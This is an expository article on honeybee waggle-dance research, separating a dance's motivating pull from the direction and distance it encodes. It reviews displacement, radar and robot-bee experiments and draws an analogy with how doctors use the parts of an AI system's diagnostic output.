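# Do receivers use what a signal says? Honeybee recruits who ignore dance directions, and people who act on AI explanations and recommendations

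## The waggle dance, and what it means to use a message's content

A honeybee performs the waggle dance inside the hive after she has found a good source of food. She runs a short way across the comb while shaking her abdomen from side to side, circles back to where she started, and runs again. The direction and duration of the run correspond to the direction and distance of the food. Other bees gather around her and follow her movements, and many then leave the hive to forage. Karl von Frisch, the Austrian zoologist who worked out the code, shared the 1973 Nobel Prize for the discovery.

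Not all followers go where the dance points. A bee may follow a dancer closely through several runs, then leave the hive and fly in another direction to a patch of flowers she has visited before. Grüter, Balbuena and Farina (2008), in *Informational conflicts created by the waggle dance*, found that experienced foragers usually do this when the dancer carries a familiar food scent. The dance may well have prompted such a bee to leave, but its directions did not decide where she flew. People can respond to advice from an AI system in much the same way. A user may accept an answer more readily because it comes with an explanation, and might have accepted it just as readily with a different explanation.

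### Direction and distance

Western honeybees usually dance in the dark on a vertical comb, where a dancer cannot point at the food, so she uses the upward direction in place of the sun. A waggle run straight up the comb means that the food lies towards the sun's azimuth, the compass direction of the point on the horizon below the sun (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026, *The audience shapes the information content of the honey bee waggle dance*). A run 90° to the left of vertical means that the food lies 90° to the left of the azimuth. A dance follower is a bee that stays close to the dancer, facing her, for at least one waggle run. The follower uses her antennae to track the dancer's body by touch.

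Suppose that a dancer runs 40° to the right of vertical at midday, when the sun stands due south, at a compass bearing of 180°. The food then lies 40° to the right of the sun. For an observer who faces south, right is west, so the bearing of the food is 180° + 40° = 220°, roughly south-west. In general:

bearing of the food = azimuth of the sun + angle of the run (clockwise from vertical)

By late afternoon the sun has moved to, say, 240°. The food is still at 220°, so a returning dancer must now run at 220° − 240° = −20°, which is 20° to the left of vertical. A University of Sussex leaflet (2011) gives a similar example: for flowers south of the hive, a bee dances to the right of vertical in the morning and to the left in the afternoon. An angle on the comb therefore has no fixed compass meaning, and a follower can use it only together with the sun's current position.

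The duration of the waggle run corresponds to distance. Kohl and Rutschmann (2021), in *Honey bees communicate distance via non-linear waggle duration functions*, trained bees to feeders at nine distances along a forest road and timed their dances from video. The average run lasted 0.41 seconds for food 100 m away and 2.20 seconds for food 1.7 km away. The increase flattened with distance, and the equation that fitted best, with *t* in seconds and *d* in kilometres, was:

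t = 0.1993 + (2.0018 / 0.6717) × (1 − e^(−0.6717d))

Solving for *d* gives about 470 m for a one-second run and about 1.4 km for a two-second run. If the midday dancer's run lasts one second, the food is about 470 m from the hive on a bearing of 220°, or about 360 m south and 300 m west. Direction and distance together make up the dance's vector information.

These figures are approximate. Bees gauge distance by optic flow, the movement of the landscape across their eyes as they fly, and Kohl and Rutschmann stress that species and subspecies differ in how they convert distance into run duration. Single runs also deviate from the dance's average direction by 10–15°, according to Ai, Okada and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroethology of the Waggle Dance*. At 470 m, an error of 15° puts a bee about 120 m to one side of the food. A follower can reduce the error by staying for more runs, although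 some leave after one or two.

### What else a follower receives

A dancer also carries the smell of the flowers she has visited. *Decoding the Language of the Bee* (von Frisch, 1973), his Nobel lecture, describes two groups of bees from one hive, one collecting from linden blossom and the other from robinia. After a pause in feeding, bees returning from either flower roused only the group that had been collecting from it. Scent also guides newcomers in the field. When von Frisch added peppermint oil to a feeder beside the hive, new bees arrived within minutes at that feeder and at other peppermint-scented bowls in the meadow, but ignored bowls scented with lavender, fennel or thyme.

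Dancers often pass nectar to other bees mouth to mouth, and the receivers learn the food's scent from it. *Network-based diffusion analysis reveals context-specific dominance of dance communication in foraging honeybees* (Hasenjager, Hoppitt and Leadbeater, 2020) points out that following a dance, taking nectar and touching a returning forager with the antennae can each prompt a bee to look for food. Only the dance gives a location, but a follower may do all three in one encounter, so it is hard to tell which one prompted her to search.

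Dances can also simply arouse other bees. Foragers dance longer and in a livelier way when the syrup at a feeder is sweeter. In one of von Frisch's early experiments, two groups of bees fed at separate bowls until both ran dry. He then refilled one. Dancers from the refilled bowl roused both groups, and the second group flew to their own bowl, which was still empty. Ai and colleagues report that foragers dancing on open, empty comb recruit three times as many nestmates as those dancing on capped brood comb, apparently because open comb carries the dance's vibrations better.

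In *The Scent of the Waggle Dance*, Thom, Gilley and colleagues (2007) identified four substances in the scent of dancing bees that other foragers returning from the same food produce only in minute quantities. When they blew three of these, as a vapour, onto the dance floor, the part of the comb where most dancing takes place, more bees left the hive than after a puff of the solvent alone. The vapour held no information about any food site, so it cannot have directed the bees to one. But it may not have acted on the departing bees directly. At least one dancer was present in every trial, and a follow-up, *Hydrocarbons Emitted by Waggle-Dancing Honey Bees Increase Forager Recruitment by Stimulating Dancing* (Gilley, 2014), traced an increase in recruitment to an increase in dancing. Some of the extra bees could therefore have got directions from extra dances before leaving.

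### Pull, content and content use

Three terms distinguish these effects. **Pull** is the effect a signal has on receivers regardless of the information it carries, such as getting a bee to leave the hive. **Content** is the information itself, which in a dance is the direction and distance of the food. **Content use** means that the receiver's behavior depends on the content, so she would have acted differently if the content had been different and the delivery the same. Ai and colleagues distinguish similarly between an "informative" and a "motivational" function of the dance.

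None of this requires a bee to intend or understand anything. Mann argues in *Attribution of information in animal interaction* that when sender and receiver have common interests, it is correct to describe a signal as carrying encoded information, whatever the sender's cognitive powers, and uses the waggle dance as the standard example. But the receiver may not use that information. Ai and Farina (2023), in *In search of behavioral and brain processes involved in honey bee dance communication*, distinguish bees that decode the location from bees that follow the dancer but ignore the location.

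The smell of linden on a dancer identifies the kind of flower, so a bee who responds to linden and not to robinia is using that information. She can do this without using the direction and distance given by the dance, so a test of whether she uses those has to keep the scent constant.

A forager may have private information, which is knowledge from her own experience, about a food site A. She follows a dance that indicates either A or a site B that is new to her, and then leaves the hive. If she uses the dance's content, she flies to the site it indicates, but if the dance only prompts her to forage, she returns to A.

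| | Dance indicates A | Dance indicates B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bee uses the content** | flies to A | flies towards B |
| **Bee responds to pull only** | flies to A | flies to A |

In all four cases, an observer at the hive could truthfully record that the bee followed the dance and then foraged, so that record is not evidence that she used the dance's content. Her arrival at the indicated site is not enough either, because both bees arrive there in the left-hand column. The two bees can be distinguished only by comparing across a row, since only the first bee's destination changes when the indicated site changes from A to B.

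The comparison works only if everything else about the dance stays the same. If the dances for B were also livelier, went on longer, or smelled of a different flower, any of these could explain a difference in behaviour. Testing for pull requires another comparison, between bees that meet a dance and similar bees that do not. A bee can show both effects at once if the dance gets her out of the hive and its directions determine where she goes. A bee that fits the second row may still be able to read the dance. She may have registered the directions to B and gone to A anyway, which is still a failure of content use because the term concerns what she does.

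Natural dances rarely differ in only one respect. Lin and colleagues removed bees from the dance floor with a suction device and found that the remaining foragers danced less often, made fewer runs per dance, and indicated both direction and distance less precisely. An observer who compared precise dances with imprecise ones would therefore also be comparing long dances with short ones, and large audiences with small ones. A robot can avoid some of this confounding. *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers* (2018) describes one that performs the dance in a standard way for any direction and distance the experimenter chooses.

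### The parts of an AI's output

A dance has two pieces of content, and a bee needs both to find the food. An AI's output can have more, and a person can use one piece without the rest. Suppose an AI system examines a chest scan and gives a diagnosis of pneumonia, a confidence level of 85%, a reason (a shadow in the lower left lung) and two sources (clinical guidelines). A doctor who enters "pneumonia" in the patient's record may have used only the diagnosis.

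The bee comparison applies to each part. An experimenter changes one part, keeps the rest the same, and checks whether the doctor acts differently.

| Part of the output | Change | What content use would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended option | "pneumonia" becomes "no pneumonia" | the doctor's diagnosis moves the same way |
| Confidence level | 85% becomes 55% | the doctor accepts the answer less often, or orders another test |
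| Reasons | the shadow is in a place where the scan shows none | the doctor accepts the answer less often |
| Sources | the guidelines do not support the diagnosis | the doctor accepts the answer less often |

Pull has a counterpart here too. If the doctor accepts the diagnosis more often when a reason accompanies it, but equally often whether or not the reason fits the scan, then the reason's presence, not its content, influenced the doctor. The doctor could still be making full use of the recommended option. Asking whether the doctor acted on the AI's output is therefore too coarse, because a doctor who used the recommended option may or may not have used the reasons or the sources.

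The doctor's own first reading of the scan corresponds to the bee's private information. If the doctor had already concluded pneumonia, agreeing with the AI is no evidence of influence, just as flying to A after a dance for A is no evidence that a bee used the dance if it already knew about A. The informative cases are those where the AI's answer differs from what the doctor would have concluded alone.

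Testing the effect of one part of a message is harder with an AI than with a robot bee, because the parts of an AI's output depend on one another. An experimenter can change the angle of a robot's dance without changing its duration. But if an AI's answer is changed from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia", a reason that points to a shadow no longer makes sense, so it has to be changed or removed too. Reasons are easier to isolate than recommendations, because an experimenter can replace a good reason with a poor one of similar length and tone without changing the recommendation.

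### The dispute between von Frisch and Wenner

Biologists long disagreed about whether bees that follow a dance use the direction and distance in it. Recruits are bees that arrive at a food site new to them after contact with bees that forage there. Von Frisch held that recruits read the dance and fly accordingly. The American biologist Adrian Wenner and colleagues accepted that a human observer could read direction and distance from a dance, but held that recruits find the food by smell alone.

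Von Frisch replied with an experiment similar in design to the comparison above. Bees collected food 230 m from a hive, and plates with the same scent stood in that direction and in three others. He laid the hive on its side and screened off the sky, so the dancers could not orient by gravity or the sun and danced in all directions. Recruits came in large numbers to the plates in all four directions. When he set the hive upright, the recruits turned towards the feeder within minutes, and soon none came to the plates in the other three directions. The scents in the field did not change, so smell alone is a poor explanation for the shift.

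Von Frisch's experiments did not end the argument. He could not watch recruits in flight, so he could count them only where they landed, and they landed only at plates that smelled of the food. Menzel and Daumer (2025), in *Karl von Frisch*, conclude that experiments with scented stations could never fully rule out smell as the guide. Ruling it out became possible in 2005, when researchers used radar to follow recruits over their whole flight, with no scent at the feeder.

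## Can bees read the dance? Recruits released away from the hive

A bee that follows a dance and then flies to an old feeding site may be ignoring directions she could have used, or she may be unable to use them. Her choice is evidence of how she treats the dance's content only if she can read it. In the 1970s the American biologist James Gould tested whether bees can read the dance by arranging for followers that could read it to get a direction in which the dancers had never flown.

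### Sending recruits to the wrong place

If a lamp shines on the comb, bees treat it as the sun and measure the angle of the waggle run from the lamp instead of from vertical. Painting over a bee's ocelli, three small simple eyes on top of its head, makes it less sensitive to light. Gould painted the ocelli of the dancers but not the followers, then set a lamp to a brightness that only the followers would take for the sun. The dancers continued to dance by gravity, while the followers read the dance by the lamp.

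Take the midday dancer from the earlier example, whose food lies on a bearing of 220°. She runs 40° to the right of vertical. Suppose that the lamp stands 90° to the right of vertical. To a follower who takes the lamp for the sun, the run points 50° to the left of it:

bearing the follower reads = azimuth of the sun + (angle of the run − angle of the lamp) = 180° + (40° − 90°) = 130°

If a recruit uses the dance's directions, she flies south-east, although the dancer has been feeding in the south-west. Griffin reports in *Expanding Horizons in Animal Communication Behavior* that most of Gould's recruits went to the place the dance indicated, not where the dancer had fed.

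Moving the lamp changed the direction that followers read from the dance and almost nothing else. The dancers visited the same feeder, brought back the same smells and danced in the same way wherever the lamp stood. Wenner's smell-only theory therefore predicts that recruits would go to the real feeder. Griffin adds that the theory leaves the match between dances and food locations as an unexplained coincidence.

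Other researchers misled recruits about distance. A bee that flies through a narrow tunnel sees the walls rush past, so she overestimates how far she has flown. Esch, Zhang and colleagues found in *Honeybee dances communicate distances measured by optic flow* that foragers fed in such a tunnel danced as if the food were much farther away. According to Biology Pages' *Honeybee Communication*, dancers that had fed only 11 m from the hive indicated about 70 m, and most of their recruits bypassed the tunnel and looked for food at about that distance. Scientific American reports that the recruits still set off in the correct direction. Bees searching for the smell of the feeder would have had no reason to fly six times too far.

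Gould, like von Frisch, could count recruits only where they arrived. J. R. Riley of Rothamsted Research in Britain told Live Science (*Dancing Bees Speak in Code*) that a direct flight to a feeder should take about a minute, but that recruits often took five or ten minutes to find it. Some scientists had therefore suggested that the dance merely excites bees, which then leave the hive and search for a scent trail.

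### Tracking recruits by radar

In *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005) used harmonic radar to follow recruits over their whole flight. A small transponder glued to the bee's back returns the radar signal at twice its frequency, so the receiver can separate the bee from the echoes of trees and ground.

The team trained a few bees to an unscented feeder 200 m east of the hive. When these bees danced, the team caught followers as they left the hive, choosing only bees that had never visited the feeder, and fitted each with a transponder. The 19 they released at the hive flew east, towards the feeder.

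Those flights alone do not show what guided the bees. A recruit that used the dance and a recruit that somehow smelled or recognised the feeding place would both have flown east. The researchers therefore carried another 17 recruits to sites 200 to 250 m from the hive before releasing them. The possible explanations now predict different flights:

| What guides the recruit | Released at the hive | Released 200–250 m away |
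|---|---|---|
| Smell of the feeder, or familiar landmarks near it | flies to the feeder | flies to the feeder |
| Direction and distance in the dance | flies 200 m east, to the feeder | flies 200 m east, and misses the feeder |
| Only an urge to forage | no shared direction | no shared direction |

The displaced recruits flew the same direction and distance they would have flown from the hive. Because they started 200 to 250 m away from it, they ended up about that far from the feeder, in places where no dancer had been. If they had been following a smell from the feeder or steering by landmarks around it, they would have flown towards the feeder instead. There was also no stream of foragers to follow along the displaced route. The recruits had never flown to the feeder themselves, so the dance is the only remaining source of the direction and distance they flew.

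The straight part of a recruit's flight ends where she begins to turn and search. Averaged across the radar tracks, this end point lay within 6 m of the feeder. Individual bees could miss by much more, because errors on opposite sides cancel out in an average. Only two of the 19 bees released at the hive landed on the feeder. The others had used the information in the dance, but it was not enough to find an unscented dish in a field. The search also explains why recruits arrive so slowly, which had puzzled biologists. A recruit covers most of the distance quickly and then spends minutes searching.

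Later radar studies had similar results. One team released 47 recruits at a hive, and three landed on an unscented feeder. In another experiment, none of 21 did. Including Riley's bees, five of 87 recruits landed. An experimenter who counted only arrivals would have concluded that hardly any of them had used the dance.

### A dancer that had never been to the food

A real dancer may bring back cues from the food site that the experimenter has missed, whereas a robot has never been there. In 1992 a team led by Axel Michelsen reported that bees searched more in the area indicated by a mechanical dancer. But *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers* points out that the team did not film bees following the machine, scented the places where it counted recruits, and could not track flights.

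The newer machine, RoboBee, addressed those gaps. It moved a bee-sized replica made of sponge wrapped in plastic, with a vibrating wing and a tube that supplied drops of sugar water. The researchers kept the replicas in the hive for several days so that they would smell like the colony. They trained bees to two feeders, A and B, each 200 m from the hive, and removed both before the tests. To change the site that RoboBee indicated, they changed only the angle of its dance.

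Over 13 days the team recorded 80 cases in which a bee followed at least three waggle runs in a row. Bees followed the robot for 7.2 runs on average, compared with 5.5 for live dancers. But most of these followers had no identifying tag, and the team tracked only four bees, over eight flights.

One of the four knew feeder A and followed 31 runs indicating B, which was new to her. She flew to B first, then looped round to A. Another knew B and followed 47 runs indicating C, a place that had never had a feeder. She first flew in a direction between those of B and C, then turned towards B. A third bee had fed at both A and B. She flew to A after following 14 runs indicating A, and less than half an hour later she flew to B after following 29 runs indicating B.

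The third bee's destination changed with the indicated site, but she knew both places and might have alternated between them anyway. The first bee is better evidence because she had no memory of B. The researchers call their numbers anecdotal. The RoboBee results suggest that a dance can direct a bee even when no real forager performs it, but the main evidence that recruits can read the dance comes from the displacement experiments.

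### Combining the vector with a remembered landscape

Riley's displaced recruits flew as if they had started from the hive. This leaves open whether a recruit only follows an instruction, such as "200 m east", or works out where the food is in an area she already knows. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, tested this near a German village, with an unscented feeder 384 m from the hive on a bearing of 60°. They tested 369 recruits. Their analysis of searching includes 47 released at the hive and 173 released at five other sites in the colony's foraging area.

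The displaced bees first flew in roughly the danced direction, but more slowly and less directly than bees released at the hive. Those released east of the feeder cut this flight short. The bees then searched. If the dance had given them only a direction and distance to fly, they should have searched around the virtual feeder, the point they would reach by following these from their release site. Many went there, but more than half the bees in every displaced group also made at least one run towards the real feeder. Among the bees released at the hive, 82% did so.

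The researchers conclude that a recruit places the danced location on a mental map and can set a course to it from elsewhere. A simpler possible explanation for part of their evidence is that some bees had started to drift home. The share of bees that came closer to the real feeder than to the virtual one was 17% and 28% at the two sites west of the feeder, but 45%, 69% and 94% at the three sites east of it. The hive also lay west of those three sites, so bees drifting home from them would have approached the feeder too. The researchers left out the final, straight flights home, but a bee may turn homewards earlier. This explanation works less well for one of the western groups, whose members made runs towards the real feeder almost as often as the bees released at the hive.

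A comparison with bees from a distant colony gives stronger evidence that familiar land matters. These bees had followed dances for a feeder at nearly the same distance and direction from their hive as the local recruits' feeder was from theirs. When the researchers released 78 of them at two of the same test sites, where the land was unfamiliar to them, they hardly acted on the dance directions. They made few vector flights, and those were short. Most circled near the release point and then disappeared from the radar.

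Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025) asked in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures* whether recruits expect to see what the dancer saw on her way to the food. The dancers flew north along a gravel road to a feeder 431 m away. The team released recruits at the hive, on a similar road, or on open grassland 185 m from that second road.

| Release site | Recruits released | Flew a vector flight |
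|---|---|---|
| Hive | 21 | 21 (100%) |
| Similar gravel road | 24 | 19 (79%) |
| Grassland | 21 | 12 (57%) |

The grassland group differed significantly from the hive group, but the difference between the road and grassland groups could be due to chance. These two groups differed more clearly in their search flights. Bees released on the second road searched along it, about as straight as bees released at the hive. Bees released on the grassland made more winding searches, mostly near the release point.

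As evidence against a general preference for following roads, Wang and colleagues point out that bees from the distant colony did not follow roads when released beside them. They also re-examined recruits whose dancers had flown over grass to a different feeder. One group released beside a road did not search along it, but another group did. The group that did was released at the same spot on the second road that the 2025 experiment used. The feeder their dancers had visited stood beside this road, which may explain the searches, but the comparison does not settle whether recruits expect a road because the dancer flew along one.

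The two studies also strengthen the case that recruits use the dance. They took place at almost the same spot, with the feeder on a bearing of 60° in one and 344° in the other. In each, recruits released at the hive searched around the danced location, so their flights changed with the danced direction. But the studies also show why individual bees are hard to score. A recruit that leaves the danced vector because she recognises the land may still be heading for the danced location, so a test that accepts only flights along the vector would miss some recruits that use what the dance says.

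### Which followers the researchers tested

Riley's team caught recruits as they left the hive straight after a dance, and used only bees with no private information about the feeder. This excluded followers that had fed there before and those that stayed in the hive. Wang's teams chose recruits in a similar way and also left out bees that flew straight home after release, so their figure of 21 vector flights from 21 bees describes a selected group.

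The surroundings may also have made recruits more likely to follow the dance. Wang's teams worked over mown grassland in late summer and autumn, when flowers were scarce and a bee had few other places to go. The radar studies show that bees new to a site can use a dance to fly there. They do not report what proportion of all dance followers do so, and experienced foragers that already have a food site often fly to that instead.

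## Experienced foragers who follow a dance and return to a place they know

A bee that already knows a good food site has less to gain from a dance than a newcomer has. Recruits often need several trips to find the food that a dance indicates, while an experienced forager can fly straight back to flowers she knows. Biesmeijer and Seeley estimated in 2005 that bees are searching for a new site in only 12–25% of the cases in which they follow a dance. In the rest, the follower already has a site and either keeps visiting it or returns to it after a break such as nightfall or rain. Biologists call such a return reactivation.

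### A familiar scent and an unfamiliar place

Grüter and colleagues (2008) studied what such foragers do when a dance conflicts with their memory. The dancers carried a food scent that the followers knew from their own trips, but the waggle runs indicated a place where the followers had never fed. The scent could remind a follower of her old site. In 93% of cases, the followers relied on what they already knew about where to find food.

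Haste does not explain this, because the followers usually ignored the directions even when they had stayed for five runs or more.

Popular accounts tend to leave out the conditions of the experiment. According to The National's *Dancing in the dark*, 93% of bees that attend to a dance ignore its instructions and go to a food source they already know. The experiment concerned bees with field experience whose own food smelled like the dancer's, so the figure does not apply to young bees with no site to return to.

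The bees preferred to follow dancers that smelled of food they knew from the field, wherever the dance pointed. But once a bee had followed a dance, neither the dancer's scent nor the location indicated by the dance made much difference to whether the follower resumed foraging. One would expect this if dances prompted bees to leave the hive regardless of the directions given.

The result for scent seems to conflict with von Frisch's experiment, in which bees returning from linden blossom roused only the linden group. Both can be right if scent mainly affects which dancers a bee chooses to follow. Bees that prefer dancers with a familiar scent will respond to them more often overall, even if each dance they follow is equally likely to send them out, whatever its scent.

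### Seventy-seven switches and three denominators

Grüter, Segers and Ratnieks (2013), in *Social learning strategies in honeybee foragers*, trained 359 bees from four colonies to a feeder either 120 m or 600 m from the hive. They trained other bees from the same colonies to a second feeder, 120 m from the hive and in a direction about 80° from the first. The day before each test, both feeders offered rich syrup with the same scent for about an hour, so that the bees could learn to associate the scent with their own feeder.

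On the test day, the first feeder was empty and the second was full. For two hours, the team let ten bees collect from the full feeder and dance for it. Bees from the empty feeder could follow these dancers, which carried a familiar scent but gave directions to a feeder the followers did not know. The team caught any followers that arrived at the full feeder and kept them until the end of the day.

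About 80% of the trained bees (286) followed at least one of these dances. Averaged over the eight trials, 76% of them next appeared at their own empty feeder after following their first dance, 10.5% at the advertised one and 13.5% at neither. When the bees from all trials are pooled, 34 of the 286 (12%) next appeared at the advertised feeder.

Some bees changed their behavior later. By the end of the two hours, 77 had reached the advertised feeder. The share this represents depends on the denominator:

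| Denominator | Number | Share that the 77 switches represent |
|---|---|---|
| Bees trained to the first feeder | 359 | 21% |
| Bees that followed at least one dance | 286 | 27% |
| Occasions on which one of these bees followed a dance | about 1,750 | 4% |

The last denominator comes from multiplying the number of followers in each trial by the average number of dances they followed. The resulting percentage had to be low, because the team caught each bee when she arrived, so she could switch only once. Even if all 286 followers had switched, they would have accounted for only 16% of the 1,750 dance-followings. The low percentage therefore doesn't show that the directions were almost irrelevant.

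The 27% figure is the most useful for judging how many bees eventually acted on the directions. The share who did so at the first opportunity was 12%. The 4% figure measures how often following a dance led straight to the advertised feeder. A bee that follows six dances and switches after the last one counts as one success in the second row of the table, but as one success and five failures in the third.

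These percentages can vary widely between trials. In one trial 25 of 45 followers switched, and in another only one of 39 did. The day of the trial had a large effect, and the researchers suggest weather as one possible cause.

Counting bees at feeders also misses failed searches. A follower might have looked for the advertised feeder, failed to find it and then gone to her own. In the radar experiments, many recruits flew in the direction the dance indicated without landing on the food. That problem was probably smaller here, because the feeder was scented and only 120 m away. Bees that switched took an average of five minutes to reach it after the last dance they followed.

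The number of bees that went to their own feeder also does not measure how strongly the dance prompted them to go, because some would have checked it without any dance. The trained bees that followed no dance are a poor comparison group. Ai and Farina report that bees that follow dances respond more readily to sugar and distinguish scents better than nestmates that do not.

Returning to a known site can be a sensible use of the information in the hive. Flowers of one species tend to produce nectar at the same hours, so a familiar scent on a dancer is evidence that the follower's own patch may also be yielding. The follower knows where that patch is and can reach it quickly. In the experiment she flew to an empty feeder because of this inference, but among real flowers it would often be right.

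### Inferring a cause from the order of arrival

In their 2020 study, Hasenjager, Hoppitt and Leadbeater tried to separate the effects of following a dance, touching a forager and taking nectar from her. They trained 190 bees from four colonies to visit feeders 200 m from the hive, with each bee trained to one of two feeders. As in the 2013 experiment, both feeders had the same scent the day before the test, and one was empty on the day of the test. The team filmed the hive and recorded each time a marked bee followed a dance by a forager from the full feeder, took nectar from her or touched her with its antennae.

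During the tests, 56 bees reached the full feeder although they had never fed there before. In *When do honeybee foragers rely on dances?*, Hasenjager explains that the order in which they arrived can indicate how they learned of it. If bees learn of a site through one kind of contact, those with more of that contact should tend to arrive earlier. So if bees that followed more dances arrived earlier, but bees that took nectar from foragers or touched them more often did not, the bees more likely learned of the site by following dances.

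The method is called network-based diffusion analysis. Each kind of contact forms a network whose links run from bees that know the site to bees that do not. In its simplest form, with dance-following as the only network, the model is:

rate at which a bee finds the site = baseline rate × (1 + *s* × waggle runs followed)

The baseline is the rate at which she would find the site without help, and *s* measures how much each waggle run adds. In the first trial, an average bee that had followed a single run was likely to find the feeder at 10.4 times the baseline rate, so *s* was 9.4. Suppose that three bees have yet to find it:

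| Waggle runs followed | Rate relative to baseline | Chance of being the next to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 + 9.4 × 2 = 19.8 | 63% |
| 1 | 1 + 9.4 × 1 = 10.4 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 3% |

Each bee's chance is its rate divided by the sum of the three rates. The analysis calculates this chance for every real arrival, updating the contacts as the trial goes on, and finds the value of *s* that makes the observed order most probable. It then repeats this with nectar-sharing, touching and combinations of the three kinds of contact, and compares how well the models fit.

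The model also estimates the share of arrivals that each kind of contact caused. For the bee that had followed one run, 9.4 of the 10.4 units in her rate come from the dance, so the model gives a 90% probability that the dance caused her arrival. Averaged over the 56 arrivals, the estimated shares are 93.4% for dance-following (95% confidence interval 76% to 98%), 4.6% for touching and 0.1% for nectar-sharing.

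This evidence is still correlational, because the bees chose how long to follow. A bee ready to try somewhere new might both follow more waggle runs and search harder, which would explain part of the link between following and arriving. But an eager bee should also touch more foragers and take more nectar, and neither predicted who arrived first. The number of waggle runs followed was also a better predictor than total time in contact with dancers. Since each run repeats the direction and distance, this suggests that bees arrived first because they had received more of that information. The radar evidence that recruits can read this information makes the explanation more plausible.

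The team could also examine how the same dances affected bees that already knew the full feeder. These bees had stopped foraging when the team removed the feeders the day before. Of their returns to the feeder, 67 were suitable for analysis:

| Route | Arrivals at a new site | Returns to a known site |
|---|---|---|
| Following dances | 93.4% | 14.8% |
| Touching foragers | 4.6% | 37.7% |
| Taking nectar | 0.1% | 10.5% |
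| None of these | about 2% | 37% |

The figures for returning bees are rough, with an interval for touching that runs from 6.5% to 73.7%. But the contrast in the first row is large, and the dances were the same for both groups. Bees that knew the feeder did not need directions to it, so a touch or a taste could be enough to send them back. The 37% in the last row includes bees that went to check on their own and bees that responded to something the team did not record, such as the scent on an unmarked nestmate.

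A further analysis of bees that went back to the empty feeder gave a similar result. Touching and nectar-sharing accounted for most of these returns, while dancing played a limited part. So when bees in the earlier experiments followed a dance and then flew to their own feeder, the physical contact that came with the dance may have sent them out.

### Two figures of 93%

In the 2008 study, experienced followers relied on their own memory in 93% of cases, while in the 2020 study, dance-following explained 93% of arrivals. Both can be true because they are percentages of different things, and the similarity between the numbers is a coincidence.

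Suppose 100 experienced foragers follow a dance for a new site. Ninety-three fly to a site they already know, and the other seven use the dance's directions to find the new one. Of all the followers, 93% relied on private information, but of the bees that reached the new site, 100% used the dance. The 2008 figure is based on followers, and the 2020 figure is based on arrivals at a new site.

A dance can therefore be almost necessary for reaching a new site even though most followers do not go there. The 2013 counts are consistent with this. Most followers first went back to their own feeder, but a quarter eventually reached a feeder the dance had indicated.

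The 14.8% is the share of returns to a known feeder that the model attributes to dance-following. The bees could have made those flights without reading the directions. The 14.8% and the 93.4% are percentages of different things, so adding or averaging them would not give an overall rate of content use.

### Whether returning bees take in the directions

A bee that flies to her old site might have ignored the dance's directions, or she might have compared them with her memory before she left. Her flight would be the same in both cases, but in the second the directions could have affected whether she left.

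In *Coupled information networks drive honeybee (Apis mellifera) collective foraging* (2024), Hasenjager, Hoppitt and colleagues looked for such an effect in 281 bees from four colonies. Each bee knew one of two feeders, 150 m from the hive and 95° apart, and this time the feeders had different scents. The team replaced both feeders with empty ones for four hours, then refilled them and recorded which bees went back during the next hour. Of the 242 bees that did, the analysis covered 222.

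Following a dance for either feeder made a bee more likely to return to her own, but a dance for her own feeder had more than twice the effect of a dance for the other. The estimate of this difference is imprecise, and its 95% interval only just excludes zero. If the difference is real, some bees used the content of the dance to decide whether to leave, but not where to fly.

Scent is another possible explanation, because a dancer from the follower's own feeder also carried that feeder's smell. Bees that touched a forager without following her dance were exposed to the smell too, yet touching was equally effective whichever feeder the forager came from, which counts against scent alone. But location and scent always matched in this experiment, so it could not test whether a familiar scent makes a matching dance more effective. The 2008 experiments found no clear effect of location on reactivation,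 and the question remains open.

In the 2024 results, dances for the other feeder accounted for 11.6% of the returns. These dances seem to have prompted bees to go out even though their directions were for a different place. Dances for a bee's own feeder accounted for a further 24.9%, and about 15% of returns followed no recorded contact.

How long the bees followed a dance seems to have mattered less here. The best-fitting model counted each bout of dance-following once, whether the bee stayed for one run or ten. In the 2020 analysis of bees finding a new site, the number of runs predicted which bees arrived first. This difference makes sense if bees new to a site need to read the direction and distance repeatedly, while returning bees mainly need a prompt.

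The 2013 experiment also hints that bees take in some of a dance's content. When dances advertised the same place, bees whose own feeder was 600 m away followed 25% fewer runs per dance than bees whose feeder was 120 m away. Grüter and colleagues suggest that the 600 m bees noticed sooner that the distance was wrong and lost interest. A difference in direction alone had no such effect, as bees from the 120 m feeder followed 4.71 runs on average and bees that already knew the advertised feeder followed 4.72.

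Radar tracking provides stronger evidence that bees can store directions they do not immediately use. Menzel, Kirbach and colleagues (2011), in *A Common Frame of Reference for Learned and Communicated Vectors*, trained bees to feed at one place 650 m from the hive and let them follow dances for another place at the same distance. The two directions differed by 30° or 60°. The food had no scent, and nothing remained at the bees' old feeding place during the tests.

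| Angle between the two places | Flew towards the old place | Flew towards the danced place | Flew between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 30° | 12 | 7 | 4 |

These counts show the bees' headings 250 m from the hive, so they do not depend on which bees found the food. Just over half of the 35 bees set off for their old place, a much smaller majority than in the 2008 and 2013 experiments. One reason may be that these dancers carried no floral scent to remind a follower of her own site. The sample is small, however, and leaves out bees that turned back early.

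Some of the bees visited both places. In the 30° test, three flew to their old place and then straight across to the danced one, about 340 m away, along a route they had never flown. No landmark could have guided them. A person sat at the danced place, but the team estimates that a bee could see the person only from within about 30 m. These bees must have remembered the dance's directions while they flew to the old place. Recording only their first destination would have made them appear to ignore the dance.

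### When bees turn to the directions

Menzel's bees also differed in how long they had followed the dance. Bees that flew to the place the dance indicated had followed more than 20 rounds on average, a round being one waggle run and the return to its starting point. Those that flew to their old place had followed about 8 rounds in the 60° test and 16 in the 30° test, and those that stayed in the hive had followed about 7. The review *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* reports the same pattern and concludes that a follower decides whether to rely on her own experience while she is following the dance.

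By this standard, the five runs in the 2008 experiments are few. The comparison is loose, because Menzel's bees had to fly farther and had no scent to guide them to the food. But it suggests that some followers in the 2008 experiments left before they had the directions they would have needed for a longer flight.

Biologists have proposed several rules for when an animal should copy others and when it should trust its own knowledge. Under "copy if dissatisfied", a bee turns to dances when her own site yields too little food. She only has to compare her site with some internal threshold, not with other sites. Norway rats seem to follow this rule, relying more on what other rats eat when their own diet is unpalatable and low in energy. Under "copy if private information is costly", an animal copies others when checking for itself would take too much effort or be too risky. Minnows, for example,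 copy other fish more when exploring alone exposes them to predators.

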